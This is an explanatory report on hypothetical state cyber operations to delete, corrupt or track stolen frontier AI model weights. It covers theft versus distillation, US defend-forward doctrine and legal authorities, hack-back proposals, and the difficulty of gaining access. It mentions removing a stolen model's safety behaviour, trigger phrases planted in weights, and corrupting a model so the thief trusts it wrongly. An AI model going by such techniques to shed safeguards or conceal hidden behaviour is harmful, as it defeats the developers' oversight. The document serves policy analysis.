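# Offensive cyber operations to delete, corrupt or track stolen AI model weights

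## What is stolen, and what a victim state could try

In an offensive cyber operation against stolen model weights, a state uses hacking to delete or corrupt a copy of an AI model taken from one of its developers, or to find out who has the copy and what they do with it. The weights of a leading model are very expensive to produce and may matter to national security, but they are stored as a computer file. Hackers can steal that file remotely, and other hackers could in principle delete the stolen copy the same way. The case is still hypothetical, since nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole a leading developer's weights.

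### The file and its uses

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the numbers, and the developer then saves them to disk like any other data. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares models to helpers. A company controls your dealings with some of them, while others "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". He was describing models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but a thief who takes the weights of a closed model ends up in the same position.

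The size of the files is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to NVIDIA, these weights are in a format that spends four bits, or half a byte, on each number. So:

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The true figure is a little higher because the format also stores some scaling factors, but the model would still fit on an ordinary portable drive. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes.

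To run the files, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights. The computing power is for inference, which means producing answers, and RAND put its cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The architecture is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, whose team did the RAND work, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the exact architecture can't always be worked out from the weights, but he thought this a small obstacle compared with training a model. RAND put the cost of training at a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which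 are now old models.

Kimi K3 needs relatively little computation per token because it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. But the machine running it must keep all of them readily accessible, which in practice requires a cluster of data-centre chips rather than a laptop. Serving millions of people requires far more chips.

The developer's safeguards offer little protection once the weights are stolen. The developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, because the thief runs it on its own machines, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA state that whoever holds a model's published weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour.

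The stolen files don't include the methods the developer used to make them. RAND treats training data and source code as separate assets that need their own protection. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty overview, Banerjee argues that the weights reveal the architecture but little else of use to a rival's researchers. The exception is a model that its developer trained on internal documents, since the thief could get the secrets by asking the model. Banerjee also grants that a thief capable of taking the weights has probably taken many of the training secrets too.

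Recent reporting makes that plausible. Former employees said that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many company projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. A start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal Slack messaging system in under twelve hours, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of reporting by Vox. In the same article, a former OpenAI researcher said that such internal conversations can reveal how a company trains its models even if intruders never touch the weights. An operation against the stolen weights would not affect know-how taken at the same time.

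A thief also doesn't get the model's next version. How much this matters to the thief depends on what they want. In August 2024, Nevo thought that stolen models might give a rival country years of advantage. That looks high today, at least for China, because 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones. If that is right, the weights of a newly released American model would advance a Chinese laboratory by roughly half a year, and erasing them a year later would remove something the laboratory no longer needs. An unreleased model is worth more, especially one that speeds up AI research. Age hardly matters to somebody who wants help with a weapon, because a model that can help with something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a newer one. Nevo's main worry was this kind of abuse.

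### Distillation is a different loss

Theft of weights differs from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, though the two are easily confused. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They also allege that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to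 it.

The companies did all of this without breaking into the developers' storage. They queried the models through programming interfaces, cloud providers and aggregators, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and used a grey market of proxies, or "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model in the calculation above. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures from November, the company acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that it connects with attempts to copy its models. OpenAI attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

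After a distillation campaign, there is no stolen file for a victim state to target. The rival has collected text and trained its own model, with different weights and perhaps a different architecture. To delete what the rival gained, the state would have to destroy the rival's own product. The immediate steps that the agencies recommend are therefore domestic: better detection, shared intelligence among companies, and subtly altered answers for suspected distillers.

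Stealing the weights also makes distillation easier. The thief can distil at leisure, with no account to lose, and can read the intermediate reasoning that OpenAI hides from its customers. The result is a derivative model, meaning any model the thief makes from the stolen one by further training, compression, merging or distillation. A derivative can keep much of the stolen model's capability in a file that looks nothing like the original.

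### The public record

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. But those files became public, so there was no single thief to pursue.

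No confirmed theft of model weights appears to have surfaced in 2026 either, though several breaches came close to them. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). In October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

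The lack of a confirmed theft is probably weak evidence that none has happened. Intruders can stay hidden for a long time. Governments tend to classify their losses, and companies, as Nevo remarked, often play theirs down. A state that had stolen a frontier model would also want to keep quiet. Nevo illustrated the risk from insiders with a calculation. If 50 employees can read the weights, and the head of the company is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%. That leaves a chance of nearly two in three that at least one is not. The 98% is a guess, and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent of one another, so it is only an illustration, but it shows why people plan for a theft that nobody has yet confirmed.

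### What would count as success

In cyber espionage, an intruder copies information and leaves the system working as before. A cyber attack, in the strict sense, alters or destroys something. People often call both attacks, but the difference matters here. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, hackers used a software update to deliver a backdoor to 18,000 organisations. They then picked more than 200 of these, including several US government departments, and copied emails and documents for about 14 months. Investigators attribute the hack to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. On Nevo's account, it was espionage despite its scale. Stealing weights is also espionage, so a state that responds by wiping the thief's servers is answering espionage with a cyber attack, and has to justify the escalation.

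Deleting stolen weights counts as an attack under any definition. The operation succeeds only if the thief has no usable copy left, including backups and any derivative that does the same job. This is a demanding standard, because a single surviving copy means the operation has failed. A partial deletion might still delay the thief, which can be worthwhile, but a planner should argue for that aim separately.

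A corruption operation succeeds if it leaves the thief with a copy that is unusable or that it wrongly trusts. These two goals conflict, because if the model starts to produce nonsense, the thief's engineers will notice and look for a clean backup. To keep their trust, the model has to work well enough that nobody investigates, while failing or misleading them in the cases the victim cares about. Altering files on the thief's machines is an attack, but a flaw that the developer put into its own weights before the theft is harder to classify, since it involves no intrusion into anyone's systems.

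A tracking operation succeeds if the victim state reliably knows where the weights are, who uses them and for what. If it involves breaking into computers, it is espionage, at least as long as the intruders only read data. Tracking leaves the thief's copy working, so by itself it does not stop the thief from using the weights. But deletion depends on tracking, because a state cannot know that it has erased every copy unless it first knew where every copy was.

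### Who holds the copy

How hard it is to delete, corrupt or track stolen weights depends on who took them and where they put them. No theft has been confirmed, so there is no described case of how a thief stores weights. The likely habits of each kind of thief have to be inferred from what it would want the model for.

A state laboratory, such as a weapons institute or a branch of an intelligence service, wants the model for its own work and wants nobody to know. Banerjee thinks it unlikely that a state would publish stolen weights, because being found out would harm it diplomatically. Offering the model to the public would carry the same risk, since the developer could recognise it, for instance by entering a secret phrase that it had trained the model to react to. The laboratory would probably have few users and keep few copies, on an air-gapped network, with a backup in a safe, so a victim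 state would have less to find and much more difficulty reaching it.

A state-backed company would use stolen weights to build products, so it would run them on large clusters where many engineers work. These clusters are more likely to have network connections that an intruder could use. The company also has a motive to blend the stolen model into its own, because the resulting derivative is more useful and easier to deny. The six companies in the advisory are accused of distillation, not weight theft, but they are examples of this type of company. They are commercial firms building rival models, and their government probably knows how they do it. They are also short of chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. This shortage may narrow the search for copies in heavy use, but not for a backup in storage.

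Criminal groups may have limited use for stolen weights, because running them takes expensive computing power. The nearest evidence concerns stolen access to models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that researchers at the security firm Symantec built to look like an unprotected AI service. Criminals sent it the full instructions for an automated hacking agent, expecting a real model to carry them out at its owner's expense. A gang with terabytes of frontier weights would have to pay for the computing power itself, so it would more likely try to sell them. Banerjee imagines states paying upwards of $100 million but doubts that the weights are worth it while openly published models are only months behind. The gang's copies would sit badly guarded on rented servers or hacked machines, each buyer would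 have another copy, and there would be no list of buyers. A gang might also post the files online. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, and erasing them would have as little value.

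## Defend forward and persistent engagement: does the doctrine cover stolen weights?

If a foreign laboratory stole a leading American model, US officials who wanted to hack the stolen copy would already have a policy to draw on. Since 2018 the US military has openly claimed the job of disrupting hostile hackers inside foreign networks, under the names "defend forward" and "persistent engagement". This doctrine was written with continuing intrusions in mind. An intrusion to steal weights may be over by the time anyone acts, so it is debatable how far the doctrine applies.

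### What the two terms mean

The Department of Defense introduced defend forward in its 2018 Cyber Strategy. In the public summary, the department promised to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict. In practice, American operators enter the servers that hackers use to launch intrusions, instead of waiting for the intrusions to reach American networks.

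US Cyber Command, the part of the military that conducts these operations, calls its matching approach persistent engagement. According to its 2018 Command Vision, rivals hack American targets constantly but keep each intrusion small enough not to start a war. If the United States responds only to the worst incidents, its rivals can pile up small gains that together shift the balance of power. Cyber Command therefore wants to contest them all the time, as close as possible to where their operations begin. A rival that has to keep repairing and defending its own systems should have less time to attack.

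Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2022), in *Cyber Persistence Theory*, turned this into a general theory. Goldman and Harknett had both worked at Cyber Command. They and Fischerkeller argue that deterrence, which kept the peace between nuclear powers by threatening punishment, doesn't suit cyberspace. Computers are always connected and new flaws keep turning up, so a state can take what it wants without threatening anybody. They call the result a cyber fait accompli, in which one state makes a gain on its own and keeps it because the victim doesn't know, can't respond or chooses not to. A secret theft of model weights would be a clear example. The authors' remedy is to hold the initiative by dealing with the flaws before a rival can exploit them.

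The Defense Department kept defend forward in its 2023 strategy and widened the target slightly to include the "supporting ecosystems" of hostile hackers. It described its operations since 2018 as disrupting malicious activity before it could affect the American homeland. It also conceded that cyber capabilities do little to deter anyone when a state holds them in reserve or uses them in isolation.

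Cyber Command also runs hunt-forward missions, in which another government invites an American team to search its networks for intruders. These missions are defensive and need the host's consent, so Cyber Command can't use them to get into a thief's laboratory. They might still help after a theft, because hackers often move stolen files through machines in other countries, and a team searching a friendly government's networks could find a copy of the weights or traces of one.

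The White House used stronger language in March 2026. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) says the United States must "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks and systems", and lists intellectual property theft among the greatest threats to global economies. But the strategy is only seven pages long, and the law firm Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes it as a statement of intent more than a detailed policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. A presidential directive on AI followed in June, which offers companies partnerships to secure leading American AI against global threats, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).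 Those partnerships would help prevent theft, but a developer whose weights had already been stolen would need other help.

### Who may order an operation

Congress has given the defence secretary fairly broad authority to conduct cyber operations. Section 394 of title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, allows them when "appropriately authorized". The permitted purposes include responding to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power against a "United States person", a term that covers American companies. So if a foreign state hacks an AI developer and takes its weights, the military has a legal basis to respond. Because a response comes after the event, the statute allows more than the doctrine does once weights have been stolen.

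Section 1632 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 confirms that the military may operate secretly in cyberspace, including outside open hostilities. It classes these operations as traditional military activities, so they do not need the written presidential finding that federal law requires for covert action. Section 1636 makes it US policy to use every instrument of national power, including offensive cyber operations, against several serious kinds of malicious foreign activity. These include activity meant to endanger a vital US interest. The government could argue that the theft of a frontier model falls into this category, especially if the model could help with weapons or speed up AI research.

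Under section 1642, if the president and the defence secretary find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is running an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on Americans in cyberspace, they may authorise Cyber Command to disrupt it in foreign networks with proportional action. The section may cover theft of weights even though that is espionage and not strictly an attack, because Congress gave attempts to influence American elections as an example of what it meant, and these aren't strictly attacks either. The words "ongoing" and "campaign" are harder to satisfy.

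What counts as "appropriately authorized" depends on a classified document. President Obama's 2012 directive required the president's approval for operations with significant consequences. Trump replaced it in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The law firm Wiley describes NSPM-13 as a delegation of authority meant to let Cyber Command act quickly, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026). It let the Defense Department start operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. Biden's officials reviewed this arrangement, and press reports in 2022 indicated that they would keep most of it. The second Trump administration also planned to re-examine it, according to Briefly's *Trump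 admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. Presidents don't have to publish such directives, as EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) points out, so outsiders can't be sure what the current version delegates.

The defence secretary could therefore probably order a deletion operation on delegated authority, though a president would very likely make the decision to wipe servers in a Chinese or Russian state laboratory. The secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation.

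A tracking operation may fall under a different legal authority. In CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding explain that offensive cyber operations traditionally run either under title 10, as military operations, or under title 50, as intelligence operations. Intelligence agencies could monitor the thief's copy under title 50. If the government later wanted to use the same secret access to erase the copy, it would need to decide which authority now applied, and the intelligence agencies might object to losing the ability to monitor it.

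Allies set different limits on such operations. Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025 that lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces enter and neutralise servers that attackers use, including servers abroad. An independent commission must normally approve this beforehand, and leaving the server alone must risk serious harm. A stored copy of a model isn't attacking anybody, so deleting it would be hard to justify under this law. Britain's National Cyber Force, which the military and the intelligence agencies run together, published its principles in 2023. Its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated, and they often aim at what it calls cognitive effect, which includes making adversaries lose confidence in their information and technology. Corrupting a stolen model, or persuading the thief that somebody has corrupted it, fits that aim better than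 erasing one copy. Whether any of these operations would be lawful internationally is disputed, partly because states disagree on whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace or only a principle.

### Does a stolen file belong in the doctrine?

Legal authority doesn't settle whether the doctrine gives a good reason to act. The argument that it does might go as follows:

- The theft of the weights is part of a continuing campaign against American AI companies.
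- The thief's network is the source of that campaign.
- Disruption there reduces the harm to the United States.
- Defending forward means disrupting malicious activity at its source, so it covers an operation against the stolen copy.

The claim about a campaign is the easiest to defend, at least for China. The Defense Department's 2018 strategy accused China of persistently extracting sensitive information from American public and private institutions. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) urges the government to treat distillation, theft and sabotage as a single coordinated campaign supported by the Chinese Communist Party. He works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Some of his evidence is solid. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google,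 and OpenAI has reported that a Chinese group called SweetSpecter has targeted the company with personalised phishing messages since at least 2024. Mahmood also reports that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights, but the belief of unnamed insiders is weak justification for an operation.

Calling all of this one campaign assumes a good deal of coordination. A company that distils Claude through fake accounts and an intelligence officer who recruits an engineer may have different bosses and aims. Even if they work together, it follows only that the United States may disrupt the continuing effort. Treating everything the effort has already obtained as a target needs a further argument. And a criminal gang that steals one model and sells it may not be running a campaign.

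The claim about the source is weaker, because the source of an intrusion is the group that carried it out, with its servers and tools, and the stolen weights may be somewhere else. Suppose a state's hackers handed the files to a research institute. Wiping the institute's storage would not stop the hackers from breaking into another developer, and disrupting the hackers, which is what Cyber Command normally means by defending forward, would leave the institute's copy intact.

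If an insider carried the weights out, there may be no hostile cyber activity to trace to a source. The malicious activity would have started in the developer's own office. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical theft in which an employee helps a foreign power get in. Ding, too, was an employee with legitimate access.

Whether disruption reduces harm depends on how success is defined. Persistent engagement is supposed to work by accumulation. An operation that forces a rival to spend a week on repairs is worthwhile, and if it fails there will be another next month. A deletion operation, however, has to erase every copy. Erasing nine copies out of ten could count as a success for persistent engagement because it made work for the thief, even though the thief can restore the model from the tenth copy and carry on. The doctrine's more forgiving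 standard makes sense if the aim is to slow down a rival laboratory, since a month's delay is useful, but it makes little sense if the fear is that somebody will use the model to build a weapon.

I think timing is the most serious difficulty. Official descriptions of the doctrine repeatedly use the word "before". The 2023 strategy refers to acting before the activity affects the homeland, and the 2026 strategy refers to acting before adversaries breach American networks. Wasil and colleagues also treat defending forward as prevention. In their scenario, a developer has paused work on a very capable model until it has better safeguards, but a foreign power steals the weights and continues the work. The government's options include defending forward, by which they mean "preemptively disrupting the attacker's cyber operations". Once the weights have proliferated, they think the government has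 few options, because the weights "cannot be 'unreleased'", and it may need international coordination among everyone who has them. They don't list an operation against the stolen copy.

This doesn't prove that such an operation is hopeless. The phrase about unreleasing weights fits a model that has spread to many holders better than it fits a copy in a single laboratory a day after the theft. Reversing a fait accompli also seems consistent with the theory, which holds that one lasts only as long as the victim is unaware of it, or unable or unwilling to respond. It would be rather odd for a doctrine to require a state to contest every intrusion and then accept every loss.

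I think the reply's logic is right, but it gives an advocate little help. Under the theory, contesting gains generally makes sense because rivals obtain them through activity that a defender can interrupt and make harder. Keeping a stolen file requires no further activity, so a rival can switch the computer off, put the disk in a drawer and still have the gain. At that point the victim is trying to take something back, which needs a separate justification and estimate of success.

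There are situations between these extremes in which the doctrine fits without strain. Copying takes time. At 100 megabits per second, a 1.4-terabyte file, the approximate size of Kimi K3, takes:

1.4 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours

A careful thief might transfer the weights much more slowly to avoid attention. Cutting off the transfer, or emptying the relay server where the pieces are collecting, clearly counts as disrupting malicious activity. So does disabling the hackers' infrastructure before they come back for the next model. If the thief later uses the stolen model to hack American companies, the cluster that runs it becomes a source of hostile activity, and Cyber Command could treat it like any other attack server. Watching the thief also fits the doctrine, since the Command Vision includes learning about adversaries' intentions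 and capabilities. Erasing a copy that the thief quietly uses for research falls outside the doctrine, or at least at its very edge.

### Whether the doctrine has worked

Whether the doctrine works is a separate question from whether it applies. Cyber Command's leaders believe it works, as the Department of War's *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says* reports. The best-known example dates from the 2018 midterm elections, when, according to press reports, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda on social media. A short interruption was enough because the company needed its connection in the days around the vote. A thief with a copy of a model has no comparable deadline, except perhaps the date when the model becomes obsolete.

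Shah and Harding think that more frequent and more sophisticated American operations against criminals might help to restore deterrence, since hostile states would notice them. They want the government to start cautiously, with a pilot such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. Mahmood is more combative in tone and tells the government to go "on offense", but his recommendations are much milder: security standards for developers, protection for whistleblowers, shared information about distillation, simulated attacks on companies by the NSA, and an intelligence assessment of Chinese AI. He doesn't propose hacking anybody. He also describes a future in which China breaks into American developers' servers and deletes training checkpoints, and he calls that a substantial escalation. That judgment is a problem for anyone who wants to do much the same thing to a Chinese laboratory.

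Jason Healey, who worked on cyber policy at the White House, made one of the earliest criticisms of the doctrine in *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace*. He accepts Cyber Command's diagnosis and calls its operational model appropriate, but he worries that the contest will have no end. Each side can see its own intrusions as defensive and the other's as aggression, and a doctrine of continuous contact gives neither an obvious place to stop.

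Events since 2018 give reasons to doubt the doctrine. The SolarWinds hackers were inside American government departments and companies for most of 2020, while the doctrine was in force. In 2024, Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was found to have spied on American politicians through US broadband providers. Neither case shows that the doctrine failed in general, because nobody outside government knows how many other intrusions it stopped, but that lack of evidence also weakens official claims of success. Years of forward operations haven't reliably kept determined state hackers out, so a government shouldn't expect them to prevent a theft of weights and spare it from deciding what to do about the stolen copy.

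Some critics also think that offence is drawing attention away from defence. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, points to the deep cuts made at CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence, while the White House was announcing more ambitious operations. The objection is especially strong for model weights, because good security can prevent the theft, whereas an offensive operation starts after the weights have already been stolen.

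### Taking back stolen files

The idea of entering a thief's network to recover or destroy stolen data is older than defend forward, and it began as a proposal for private companies. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China, led the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property. In 2013 it reported growing calls to let companies retrieve their stolen information, alter it inside the intruder's network or destroy it there. A state might attempt very similar operations against stolen weights.

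The commission endorsed only part of this, although people sometimes cite it as endorsing all of it. It thought companies should be able to recover their files or make them unusable, provided they did not damage the intruder's network. It declined to recommend legalising aggressive counterattacks because of the collateral damage, the risk that people would misuse a legal right to hack, and the prospect of gentler methods such as tagging files or making them self-destruct.

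Representative Tom Graves took up part of the idea in the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills of 2017 and 2019. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime for a company to break into the computer of someone who has robbed it. The bills would have given companies a defence against prosecution if they notified the FBI and then entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt a continuing intrusion or observe the attacker's methods. A company would have lost this defence if it destroyed information that did not belong to it on another person's computer, but the wording seemed to allow it to destroy its own information there.

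Congress never passed the bills, and the rule would have been awkward to apply to AI models. The original weights clearly belong to the developer, but a derivative model mixes the developer's work with the thief's, and it is far from clear whose information it is.

Opponents of this kind of private retaliation, known as "hack back", had good reasons. Hackers usually work through other people's computers, so a company that follows the trail may break into a hospital or university that is itself a victim. An American law can't protect the company's employees from prosecution in the country where the computer is located. A company might also unknowingly ruin an intelligence operation against the same target. Much of the security industry condemned the proposals too, and according to CyberScoop, critics feared the proposals would set a dangerous precedent and lead to wider chaos in cyberspace.

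Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which Trump approved in August, the justice and homeland security departments will hire vetted companies to spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems. The companies may also destroy information. Wiley doesn't regard the programme as hack back, because the companies act for the government, under its supervision and with written approval for each operation. Each company may have to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The departments can't approve operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The two officials in charge have until 11 October 2026 to agree on the operating procedures.

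This programme could plausibly reach stolen weights held by a criminal gang. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) includes economic espionage among the typical crimes of the groups the programme targets. The programme may not target a weapons institute or an intelligence service, because the memorandum excludes any group that is an institutional part of a foreign government.

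It is unclear whether the memorandum allows operations against a state-backed company. It excludes only groups that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction, and officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This exclusion is narrower than Shah and Harding suggest when they write that the memorandum forbids operations against state-associated groups. Read literally, the wording could allow an operation against a commercial AI laboratory that took weights with some encouragement from its government. I doubt that the drafters intended this, since the White House presents the programme as a response to ransomware, fraud and sextortion. A classified annex also covers how officials choose targets and weigh other government interests, and it may well rule out such an operation.

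Another practical limit is that if a participating company finds it has unintentionally targeted a computer in the United States, it must stop and report the mistake. If a gang kept the weights on rented American servers, the company would have to stop, although the FBI could then obtain the servers much more simply through a court.

The companies may be reluctant to take part. The law firm Crowell notes in Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026) that they would have no protection from civil lawsuits over collateral damage, and that the criminals might retaliate against them. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at firms big enough to make a difference to stay away while the legal and operational risks are so poorly defined. Jason Kitka, a former Cyber Command official, called the programme "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats" in a social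 media post quoted by CyberScoop.

For thefts by states, a bill before Congress may matter more. *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains a pilot in which contractors under Cyber Command would conduct access operations, which gain entry to a target's systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, but both chambers still had to pass their versions and agree on a common text.

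## Reaching the thief's copy: access, air gaps and AI-assisted intrusion

Even with legal authority, operators need access to the thief's computers, meaning a way to run commands on them, before they can delete the stolen weights, alter them or watch them from inside the thief's network. Access usually takes months to obtain, so a victim state that starts after the theft may get in too late for the operation to matter.

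### From finding the copy to checking the result

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) breaks a cyber operation into four tasks. The hackers find a weakness in a system others designed, exploit it unnoticed, take control of the system, and keep control until they have produced the effect they want. When the target is stolen weights, the victim state also has to learn beforehand which system holds them and check afterwards that the operation worked.

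The search for a stolen copy may never start, because the victim may not know about the theft. In January 2025, about ten participants in an online session on AI security put the chance at 47% that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole a frontier model's weights in 2027 (Dean, 2025, *Security Forecast*). Even if investigators learn of a theft, they may be able to trace it only as far as a rented relay server. Heavy use of a copy requires a cluster of chips, a lot of power and engineers who talk to each other, so intelligence agencies have several ways to look for it. But once the thief has encrypted and renamed a stored copy, at most its size suggests that the file is a model.

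To enter the right network, the operators need a software flaw, a working password or a person inside. Any of these can become useless if engineers patch the software, the password expires or the person changes jobs. The operators may also get into the wrong network. A laboratory's office email and its computing cluster are often separate systems, so control of the email doesn't give them control of the cluster.

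Once inside the thief's systems, the operators need permissions that depend on their goal. Tracking may require only permission to read usage logs. Corruption requires permission to change the weights, and probably also whatever record the thief uses to check them. Deletion requires permission to erase files on every storage system that holds a copy. That may take more than one account, because a careful administrator doesn't let the account that runs the cluster control the backups too.

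Erasing the files is quick by comparison, but it usually ends the operators' access. Maschmeyer points out that such operations generally fail once discovered, because the target can remove the hackers' software and repair the flaw. An engineer whose files have vanished will disconnect machines and look for an intruder. The operators then lose their view of the network just when they need to know whether somebody is restoring the model. Tracking avoids this problem as long as nobody notices it.

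The risks multiply. Suppose each of the five stages (find, enter, gain privileges, act, confirm) has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or about one chance in three

The 80% figure is hypothetical, and the real figures depend on the thief. But even a team that is good at every stage can fail at the whole operation more often than it succeeds.

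### Why the access usually has to exist before the theft

Maschmeyer studied five disruptive cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 that were attributed to Russian hackers. They took from 3 to 31 months. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, took five years to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by six and a half months, and three of the five operations against Ukraine took longer than that (12, 19 and 31 months). An operation to delete stolen weights that took as long as those three would probably come too late to hold back a Chinese laboratory.

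States get round this by gaining access before they need it, often through an implant, which is software hackers hide in a system to keep a way in. The Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon did something similar in American communications, energy, transport and water systems. CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026) cites the assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis. An American agency that wanted the option of deleting stolen weights would have to gain access in advance to the laboratories most likely to receive them.

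The agency would have to guess which laboratories those were and maintain access for years without knowing whether a theft would ever happen. Routine maintenance can cut off that access at any time, and each discovered implant may help the thief find others. The agency might justify the effort as ordinary espionage on a rival's AI programme, with deletion as a possible extra use.

If the laboratory is well defended, a supplier may offer a way in. Microsoft reported in 2025 that another Chinese group, Silk Typhoon, had tried to penetrate IT suppliers and remote management tools, using stolen credentials to reach their customers. CSIS saw the same pattern in a July 2026 exercise with members of Congress, in which an AI agent played China. When the American side protected the main transport hubs, the agent attacked the logistics software and IT services that connected them. An AI laboratory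 also relies on outside suppliers, but breaking into one puts its other customers at risk.

Some thieves would be easier to reach. A capable agency might get into a gang's rented server within days. The fastest of the Ukrainian operations, against a government body, took three months, but it failed for a reason that matters when planning a deletion.

### Speed, intensity and control

In March 2014 Ukraine unexpectedly announced a presidential election for May, so hackers trying to disrupt it had to work quickly. A few days before the vote they disabled computers at the Central Election Commission, but in their hurry they missed the backups. The commission used these to restore its systems within about 20 hours, and the election went ahead.

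Maschmeyer explains such failures with what he calls the subversive trilemma. Hackers want three things:

- speed, meaning a short time between starting the operation and producing the effect;
- intensity, which combines how severely they harm each target with how many targets they harm;
- control over the target system and over the effects they produce through it.

He argues that a gain in one tends to cause losses in the other two, and that hackers can maximise at most two at once. If they hurry, they make more mistakes and have less time to study the system. To harm more machines, they must break into more of them, which gives more people a chance to notice. Tighter control takes longer to build and usually means choosing fewer targets.

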